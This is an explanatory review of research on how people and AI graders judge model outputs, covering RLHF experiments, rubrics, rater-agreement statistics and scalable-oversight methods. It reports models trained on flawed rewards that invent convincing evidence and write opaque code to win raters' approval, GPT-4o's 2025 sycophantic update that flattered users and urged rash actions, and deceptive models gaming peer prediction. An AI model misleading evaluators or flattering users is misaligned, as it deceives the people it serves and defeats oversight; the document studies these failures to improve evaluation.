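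Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model had learnt from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

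| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Rater error before and after | False acceptance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. With the task-specific reward, raters were less accurate than a coin toss. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

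Raters' comments help explain how the outputs misled them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stuck to one side of the argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which it often passed. One such program passed all the tests a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests.

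The researchers also trained models on ground truth instead of the imperfect rewards, and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the earlier increase in false acceptance. In the reading task, though, the ground-truth reward did not depend on the quality of the argument. The arguments were often unconvincing, and raters tended to answer that they were unsure.

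### A challenge to the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports a serious problem with the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The code also cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so the main thing it can learn is how to sound convincing.

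Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened the policy's passages. Accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original fall in accuracy therefore depended on the older model or prompting as well as the missing text.

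In a version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that many companies also cut long inputs. They said they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check long documents. Those conditions are reasonable to study, but their original paper did not mention them and presented the setup as standard practice.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people this much, but it doesn't change the finding that the raters accepted more wrong answers. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific training or the programming experiment. The programming experiment had a milder version of the flaw, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

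The flaw in the reading task makes the experiment more relevant to superhuman outputs in one respect. A rater who can't check an output is much like a reward model that can't see the passage, because both can reward only what sounds right. The comparison is imperfect because a superhuman model may be able to give the right answer, whereas the reading model usually had no way to find it. A superhuman model might therefore produce honest answers as easily as misleading ones, but training on the ratings would still do little to favor the honest ones.

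### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same mechanism appeared at a much larger scale in a commercial product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

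The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, such as those to the model's memory of users, so how much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

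OpenAI's checks before release failed. Automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched based on the users' reactions. The user trial and the clicks used in training both measured whether people liked the answers, so the trial could not provide an independent check on the clicks. If users enjoy flattery, a flattering model does well in both.

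The timing of the ratings may also have mattered. In its first statement, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can click thumbs-up when a model encourages a rash decision, long before the decision goes wrong. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

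### How persuasive AI has become

Nobody asked the models in these cases to persuade anyone, but experiments that do ask models to persuade people show how persuasive they can be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

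Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points, and the debaters moved them by 8.3. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they still moved opinions by only 9.7 points. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with an AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and conversations with professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

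The AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across groups of persuaders the number of claims correlated closely with the change in opinion. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

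These results don't give an error rate for raters. A policy proposal has no ground truth in the sense used here, and a person who changes their mind after hearing good arguments has not necessarily made a mistake. The participants were also forming their own opinions, while a rater judges an output, often with a written standard and a chance to check sources. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This decline matters less for training, because developers record ratings straight away.

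People's sense that their persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Nobody had asked them to check the claims, and they had little time to do so. In a conversation of the median length, 14 minutes, 37 claims leave about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read and reply. Raters whose job is to look for errors should do better, but only if they have time to check each claim.

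The experiment also suggests that, if the number of claims is what overwhelms people, developers could help raters by limiting how many claims they judge at once or by giving them more time for longer outputs. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, not the accuracy of ratings, so this remains untested.

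## Asking raters about cases they have never met

Giving raters more time helps only if they already have a view of the output or can form one, as they usually can with familiar outputs. When a case is unlike any they have met, they may have no view until someone asks for one, and how the question is asked can then change their answer.

### Whether there is a judgement to elicit

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed how much the form of a question can affect the answer. In a typical pair of bets from this research, one offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second when asked what each is worth. In the original experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the riskier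 bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, instead of reporting one they already had.

Judgements of AI outputs can be unstable in the same way. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes pairs of responses where the preferred one depended on whether people scored each response or ranked the two. Ghafouri and colleagues connect unstable judgements to "non-attitudes", the answers people give without a real opinion because they want to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. Even well-informed people may lack a stable opinion on a question they have never considered, so an expert may not give a considered verdict on an unusual output.

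People also respond weakly to the size of a harm. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Critics noted that the survey also gave each number as a share of the bird population, about 2% at most, so people may have seen all three as small. Still, a rater who scores outputs one at a time could easily give the same top harm score to an answer that endangers 200 people and one that endangers 200,000.

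The AI safety writer Wei Dai argues that human values may fail in unfamiliar situations, as machine-learning models do on inputs unlike their training data. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a person to a badly designed AI that has only "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs". Dai suspects that people judge sensibly in a small region of possible situations and badly outside it. If so, an AI that searched for what people like most could end up outside that region, much as a search for the most attractive world can find a siren world, which looks good but isn't.

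One reply is that people can reason explicitly about unfamiliar cases. Explicit reasoning has worked in surroundings very different from those in which humans evolved, and people can notice that something is wrong when their reasoning conflicts with their intuition. Dai answers that reasoning and intuition can both be wrong in the same direction, and that reasoning may reach the right answer only slowly, and perhaps only for a few people. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has measured how far from familiar cases human values remain reliable.

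The evidence that feedback and information help is better for ordinary cases. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people so that inconsistent choices between bets lost them money, and most of the inconsistencies disappeared after a few trades. However, consistent preferences can still be bad.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied 60,896 physician judgements of AI health advice. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds of disagreement about 2.5 times, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving raters the missing facts should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because these factors explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

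### What each format asks of the rater

A developer can ask for a judgement in several ways, and each requires a different skill.

| Format | What the rater has to do | Main difficulty with unusual outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | Place one output on a scale | Raters may not agree what the ends of the scale mean |
| Pairwise comparison | Choose the better of two | The better one may still be unacceptable |
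| Best-worst choice | Pick the best and worst of four | The rater has to keep four outputs in mind |
| Rubric | Decide whether the output meets each criterion | The author has to foresee what will matter |
| Stated confidence | Estimate the chance of being right | Confidence from familiar cases may be misplaced |
| Option to abstain | Recognise when they cannot judge | Verdicts disappear where they are already scarce |

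Best-worst choices are efficient. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that a rater who picks A as the best of four items and D as the worst has settled every pair except B and C. Reliable scores need only about twice as many sets of four as there are items, so 1,000 outputs need about 2,000 sets, while comparing every pair would take 499,500 comparisons. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters called it best, minus the share in which they called it worst.

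This format is also somewhat more reliable than a rating scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people judge how positive words and phrases were, and collected more than 64,000 judgements with each method. When they split each method's judgements into random halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for rating scales. The advantage was larger for phrases than for single words. However, four phrases are easy to read, and the advantage might disappear if raters had to compare four long research plans.

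Best-worst choices don't remove the difficulty at the top of the scale, because an output chosen as best in every set scores 1, however good it is. The best item may also be harder to identify than the worst. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), two pairs of people agreed more on the worst text (0.62 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than on the best (0.56 and 0.51). The paper attributes this to its particular texts, so it may not apply to AI outputs.

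Breaking a judgement into criteria helps only if raters understand each criterion the same way. When people rated online comments for *Rating the Raters* (2026), their agreement ranged from 0.81 on respect to 0.54 on status. Agreement is also harder to measure when a category is rare. Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts decide whether news sources were state-controlled. Their agreement was 0.93 on one set and 0.69 on another in which state-controlled sources were rare. The true figure for the second set could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.83.

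A rater's stated confidence can add information beyond the choice itself. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 95% confidence that A is better implies a much larger gap between the scores than 70% confidence does. But a rater can be certain that one answer is only slightly better, and the formula would then overstate the difference in quality. The confidence numbers also mean little unless the rater is calibrated, which means being right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure.

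Raters who can abstain don't have to invent an opinion. If a wrong verdict is five times as bad as an abstention, a calibrated rater should abstain whenever their confidence is below 80%. Most abstentions will then be on unusual outputs. If the developer discards those outputs, the reward model will have to extrapolate to the cases that raters found hardest. It is safer to send them to a specialist or to treat "unsure" as a warning, as Ziegler and colleagues did with possible injuries.

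### How the rest of the batch shifts a score

An absolute score also depends on what else the rater has seen. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) notes that raters may reinterpret part of a scale after seeing more examples. The psychologist Allen Parducci described how this happens in his range-frequency theory of 1965:

position on the scale = w × range value + (1 - w) × frequency value

The range value is an output's position between the worst output in the batch (0) and the best (1). The frequency value is the share of the other outputs that it beats. The weight w varies between tasks and is set to 0.5 here. The table shows the score that an output with a true quality of 60 out of 100 would get in each of three batches.

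| Quality of the other four outputs | Range value | Frequency value | Score from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 100 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 5.05 |
| 0, 80, 90, 100 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.55 |
| 50, 80, 90, 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.35 |

As a model improves and its poor outputs disappear, the same output's rating could therefore fall more than halfway to the bottom of the scale. The theory also predicts that the best output in every batch gets a 7, whether it is ordinary or superb. Harm ratings have the opposite problem, because one appalling output can make all the others look mild.

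Comparisons reduce this problem. In Parducci's formula, the better of two outputs always scores higher if both are in the same batch, so the other outputs can't change their order. But raters still need a shared standard for extreme cases. Suppose one answer gives complete instructions for a mild poison and another gives partial help with a lethal one. Two careful raters could disagree about which is worse because one gives more weight to severity and the other to the chance of success. More comparisons won't resolve this unless someone decides how to weigh severity against the chance of success.

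Comparisons within one batch also can't show whether its best output is better than last month's best. A developer could keep a fixed set of reference outputs, including extreme ones, and mix some into every batch. But extreme examples are hard to find before a model has produced any in real use.

### Showing people cases that have not happened

Researchers can ask raters to judge invented cases. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that does this for AI agents in simple simulated tasks. A model of the environment generates sequences of events, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Normally an agent has to do something dangerous before anyone can tell it not to, but with ReQueST the user can label the behavior before the agent tries it.

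The method looks for four types of behaviour:

- behaviour on which several versions of the reward model disagree
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can expose reward hacking
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled.

It then follows a loop:

1. Generate one sequence of each type.
2. Ask the user to label every step.
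3. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far.
4. Repeat until the user is satisfied, and only then deploy the agent.

The method chooses each sequence to maximise its usefulness plus λ × log(probability under the environment model). A high λ keeps the imagined events realistic, while a low λ allows stranger and possibly more informative events that the user may not understand. Realistic sequences worked best in a car-racing game. The method needed unrealistic ones in a navigation task, but the researchers had designed the task to require them.

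In that task, the agent trained far from a trap and then had to start near it. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained with the older methods had hardly ever come near the trap, so the user had no chance to label it. Their reward models recognised none of the unsafe positions, and the agents failed 75% of the time. However, the "user" was a program that always gave the correct label, so the experiment shows the value of asking about unseen cases but not whether people can judge them.

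*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a 3D arena while trying to avoid its hazards, and the researchers trained a simulator on the recordings. Contractors spent another ten hours watching clips generated by the simulator and drawing a curve to show how good or bad each moment was. The agent then had to collect apples without falling off the edge of the arena.

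ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, and all the falls with ReQueST were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learnt not to, but it then collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent collected two on average. A version of ReQueST that used simple labels instead of curves collected barely one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an agent eating one. Imagined cases therefore don't help much if the important events are also rare among them.

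The contractors had instructions to give negative scores near the edge, so they did not have to decide what counted as harmful. Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise danger when they see it, but acknowledge that this may fail if future AI systems tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise.

### Ruling out a wrong answer

Anyone can see an agent fall off a cliff, but perhaps no single person can judge a superhuman diagnosis. A cardiologist may still be able to rule out heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial judgements.

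Suppose each question has K possible answers and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" identifies the right answer. A "no" rules out one wrong answer, and the random choice of specialist makes every wrong answer equally likely to be the one ruled out. If q is the share of these "no" cases in which the model avoided the ruled-out answer, then:

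accuracy = (K - 1) × q - (K - 2)

For example, suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and specialists have ruled one out for each of 1,000 patients. The model chose the ruled-out diagnosis for 100 patients, so q is 0.90 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.90 - 2 = 70%. The 100 detected errors imply about 300 in total, because a wrong diagnosis has a one-in-three chance of being the one ruled out.

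Each partial judgement contains less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of n full answers takes n × (1 + (K - 2)/accuracy) partial judgements. In the example, matching 100 full answers takes about 386. With K = 16 possible answers and a model that is right 20% of the time, it would take 7,100.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing question sets. On one set of medical exam questions, partial judgements gave an average estimate of 90.6%, against 92.7% from the full answer key. They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining AI models, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones. However, they generated the partial judgements from answer keys rather than asking specialists, so the judgements contained no mistakes.

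Specialists' mistakes would distort the estimates most for the best models. Suppose specialists in the four-diagnosis example wrongly rejected the right answer in 10% of the cases in their field, independently of the model's errors. The estimate for the 70% model would fall to about 64%, and a model that was always right would appear only 90% accurate. The method also needs a complete list of possible answers. If a patient has an unknown disease, every specialist may correctly say "not mine", and the formula no longer works.

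### Rubrics that experts write in advance

Many outputs, such as medical advice, don't reduce to a choice from a list, but experts can write rubrics for them. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI built from 5,000 health conversations with the help of 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion is either met or not, and those that are met add or subtract points. If an answer earns 7 of 10 available points but loses 3 for a dangerous suggestion, it scores 40%.

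Good criteria depend on experts explaining how they judge. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed experts about specific AI outputs instead of asking for general principles, and asked which details they had noticed and what would have changed their minds. An AI grader based on the resulting standards agreed well with experts about which news sources were poor (0.79). Two AI agents that wrote their own standards scored 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison favours the first grader, because its developers had adjusted it to match experts' labels, but it suggests that AI models don't automatically arrive at experts' standards. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that human-written criteria for each question helped AI graders more than general criteria or none.

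*GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for weighting one rubric criterion above another. A more basic problem with rubrics is that their writers can't foresee every fault, such as the insult in the lesson on fractions.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics catch medical errors by inserting single errors into AI-written answers. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that about 80% of the errors could change a diagnosis or treatment. An AI model then graded both versions of each answer with the original rubrics. Counting ties as half, HealthBench's rubrics favoured the unaltered answer 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ties were the most common result. The rubrics were especially poor at detecting wrong doses, even though the clinicians agreed that these errors were serious.

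A rubric may also give no credit for a merit its writer didn't expect, and may even penalise it. Suppose a patient asks how to manage a side effect, and the rubric rewards advice on rest, fluids and timing the next dose. A brilliant answer might point out that the symptom comes from a dangerous interaction between two drugs and tell the patient to call a doctor at once. It would fail most of the criteria, because whoever wrote them assumed that the patient had understood the problem correctly.

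*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives a simpler example, a multiple-choice question about prime numbers. An answer that picks 29 because it is the only option not divisible by 3 is correct and complete, but it fails a criterion written with a different solution in mind. The paper tests such criteria by generating the best possible answer that fails the criterion, then checking whether meeting it would improve the answer. This works only if the generator can produce the alternative solution and the grader can recognise its quality.

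It isn't clear how common overly rigid criteria are. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five AI models look for flaws in the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on the same approach. A majority of the models flagged 55.9% of the criteria for testing the wrong thing, making a false assumption or demanding more than the question required. But the models agreed poorly about which criteria had which flaws, and no physicians checked their findings, so the figure is weak evidence.

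Their stronger result concerns criteria that require "all of the following", which give no credit to an answer that misses even one requirement. Splitting these criteria into separate items raised scores by 18.9 points on the conversations that contained them. When the researchers split every bundled criterion, including those that required only "at least one of the following", the ranking of six models did not change. Such rigid criteria may therefore distort scores more than they distort comparisons between models, but this result does not show how they affect the score of an answer better than any their author imagined.

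*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that rubrics may be fundamentally unsuitable for some tasks. A general criterion, such as "offers any other insight that helps the patient", would at least let graders credit insights the rubric's writers had not anticipated. But Farrow and colleagues found that general criteria revealed errors less well than specific ones, because the grader has to rely on its own knowledge. A grader who had never considered the drug interaction might not recognise it as an insight, and might mark the answer down for ignoring the question.

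## Checking ratings when there is no answer key

When nobody can specify in advance what a good answer contains, a developer may ask several raters and trust the verdict they share. Suppose three raters each judge 70% of outputs correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, because all three are right on 34.3% of outputs and exactly two are right on 44.1%. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time. But the raters with shared errors always agree, while the independent raters are unanimous on just 37% of outputs, so a developer who chose between the panels by agreement alone would pick the less accurate one.

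### Raters who share their mistakes

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a human panel with this problem. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored the same 1,600 summaries. One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd looked reliable. But the crowd's average scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.07 at most). The crowd's scores depended partly on which article a summary described, but hardly at all on which system wrote it. The experts had seen one another's scores before their final round, and the data can't prove that they were right, but the two groups can't both have been measuring the same thing well.

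Raters can also share an attitude that causes errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who viewed AI more favourably left more of its mistakes uncorrected. A developer who recruits mainly AI enthusiasts could therefore get a panel whose members agree with each other but are too lenient.

AI graders share even more of their mistakes. A standard formula converts the correlation between raters' errors into a number of independent votes:

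effective votes = k/(1 + (k - 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of raters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6 independent votes.

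The nine models' majority vote was right on 72% of items, compared with a predicted 94% if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Simulated panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but this comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so any mistake that most people share counted as correct.

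Adding models doesn't help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth only about two votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Without an answer key, though, a developer wouldn't know which model was best.

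Comparing AI graders with people has a related limit. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that the usual agreement measures can show that an AI matches human annotators but not that it is better. Their own test gives an AI credit for being closer to the other annotators than a randomly chosen person is, so an AI would still lose credit for noticing a flaw that everyone else had missed.

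### Estimating error rates from disagreement

It is possible to estimate raters' accuracy without an answer key if their errors are independent. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the best-known method, originally for errors in patients' records. A simplified case with yes-or-no verdicts shows why it can work. If two raters are right with probabilities p1 and p2, their agreement rate satisfies:

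2 × agreement - 1 = (2 × p1 - 1) × (2 × p2 - 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. In one solution, A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, so the developer has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

The full method also handles more than two verdicts and raters who err more in one direction. It works in a loop:

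1. Guess the true verdict on each item, usually from the majority.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate how often each rater gives each verdict for each true one.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true verdict, giving more weight to raters who now look accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The key assumption, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that once the true verdict is fixed, one rater's answer gives no information about another's. The assumption fails when the same feature misleads every rater. Suppose one output in five has such a feature, so all three raters get it wrong, and they judge the rest as before. The table applies the simplified equations to their new agreement rates.

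| Rater | True accuracy before | True accuracy with the misleading feature | Estimated accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 72% | 91% |
| B | 80% | 64% | 85% |
| C | 70% | 56% | 78% |

The raters have become much less accurate, but the estimates have gone up, because the equations treat every shared mistake as evidence of skill.

With real AI graders, whose errors are correlated, the method made little difference. On one of Kohli's datasets it was right on 70.7% of items, slightly worse than a simple majority vote (72.0%). On another it was slightly better (89.5% against 88.7%). *AGORA* (2026) also notes that the method sorts items into fixed classes. If quality is continuous, this causes an error that collecting more items won't remove.

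*JABER* (2026) addresses shared errors by tracking two explanations for agreement, that the label is correct and that the graders share a bias. This is sensible, but telling the two apart presumably requires some evidence that the bias doesn't affect. If every available rater shares the bias, collecting more of their judgements won't provide that evidence.

### Planting items with known answers

The probe items planted to help keep raters alert to rare harms can also provide outside evidence of the raters' accuracy. They measure accuracy even if all the raters share a misconception, provided some of the items trigger it. The estimate is rough unless there are many items. A rater who gets 45 of 50 right has an observed accuracy of 90%, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

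A bigger problem is that planted items may be easier than the real work. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a model called GLAD, which gives each rater an ability and each item a level of ease:

chance of a correct verdict = 1/(1 + exp(-ability × ease))

| Item | Rater with ability 1 | Rater with ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (ease 3) | 95% | 99.8% |
| Hard (ease 0.5) | 62% | 73% |
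| Misleading (ease -0.5) | 38% | 27% |

On 50 easy planted items, the weaker rater would make two or three mistakes and the stronger one probably none. Both would look excellent, even though they misjudge between a quarter and two fifths of the hard items. The stronger rater does worse on misleading items, which could happen if experts trust a tidy derivation that a layperson would not understand.

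Planting harder items would help, but somebody has to know the right verdict on them. Even specialists' answer keys can be wrong, as Chandra and colleagues found in physics. One solution is to take sound work and hide an error in it, as Farrow and colleagues did with medical answers. The researchers then know the right verdict, however hard the error is to find. But a superhuman output may contain errors of a kind that no person or model would think to plant.

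### Rewarding honest minority opinions

Developers could pay raters for agreeing with the majority, but a rater who notices a flaw that others will miss would then earn more by keeping quiet. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring rule that avoids this, the Bayesian truth serum. Each rater gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the other raters will give each verdict. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score as:

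score of a verdict = log(actual share/average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. The rule rewards verdicts that are more common than the raters predicted, even if they are in the minority.

Suppose 30% of raters call a proof flawed and 70% call it sound. Those who found the flaw know it is subtle and predict that 30% will call the proof flawed. The others predict 10%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 14%, so "flawed" scores log(0.30/0.14), or about 0.77. "Sound" is less common than predicted and scores -0.18.

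This rule rewards honest answers because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A rater who believes the proof is flawed will usually expect more people to call it flawed than a rater who believes it is sound would. Each rater therefore expects the average prediction to underestimate how many people share their verdict, and so expects that verdict to score well.

The same calculation can also pick the answer. The blog post *Surprising Popularity* describes a version that treats an option as more likely to be true if more people choose it than raters predicted. In the example, this correctly picks "flawed" even though 70% of the raters chose "sound". But the result depends on the raters' predictions. If the 30% who see the flaw think it is obvious and predict that 80% will see it, while the others suspect a trick and predict 35%, "flawed" scores -0.40 and "sound"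 scores 0.43. The rule then picks the majority's wrong answer. If no rater sees the flaw, no scoring rule can recover it from their verdicts.

Experiments show that the truth serum can make people more honest. Weaver and Prelec gave 133 people a list of 72 names and terms, 24 of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. People who could win $25 for a high score claimed to recognise fewer invented items and about as many real ones. This held even when the researchers paid them 10 cents for every item they said they recognised. People who could win the $25 also spent longer on the questions, so the method may help with careless raters too.

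However, unlike someone reporting whether they recognise a name, a rater can honestly believe that a flawed output is sound, and the truth serum encourages them to say so. Weaver and Prelec also acknowledge that real respondents are unlikely to meet the theorem's assumptions, such as starting from the same beliefs and updating them perfectly. In a review of such methods, Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

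### Peer prediction with AI models

Peer prediction is a related method that scores an answer by how well it helps someone predict another participant's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to train and evaluate language models. A third model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of B's answer before and after reading A's:

score of A's answer = log P(B's answer, given A's) - log P(B's answer)

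A scores 0.69 if reading A's answer doubles the probability of B's, and -0.69 if it halves that probability. The idea is that informed, honest answers should help predict one another because they describe the same world.

The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model doing the predicting had only 135 million parameters and no access to the correct answers.

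Peer prediction was a weaker guide to whether individual answers were correct. Its best correlation with correctness was 0.19, using a 500-million-parameter predictor, while direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.24. With the larger model as the predictor, the correlation fell to -0.16. When peer prediction scores were averaged within each subject, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and -0.56 in general knowledge.

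The method can reward deception when deceivers are no longer a minority. In one experiment with four copies of a model, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one copy was deceptive, but better when two or three were. A much smaller predictor was less prone to this, though its results were mixed with three deceivers. Honest mistakes that most participants share could presumably outscore correct answers too, because they also help to predict one another. Having models rank one another's anonymous answers, as *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) proposes, doesn't avoid this problem.

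### Looking for contradictions

A rater who can't check any single answer may still notice that two answers contradict each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it can't sensibly give the team a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalize this test by choosing questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then looking for cases where the model's answers break that relation. In each such case at least one answer must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which one.

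They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Leela rates each position from -1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the position doesn't affect either side's chances, so the rating should stay the same. It changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in about 180 of them. In another position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then cut this to zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended. A novice can recognise these contradictions without knowing the right rating.

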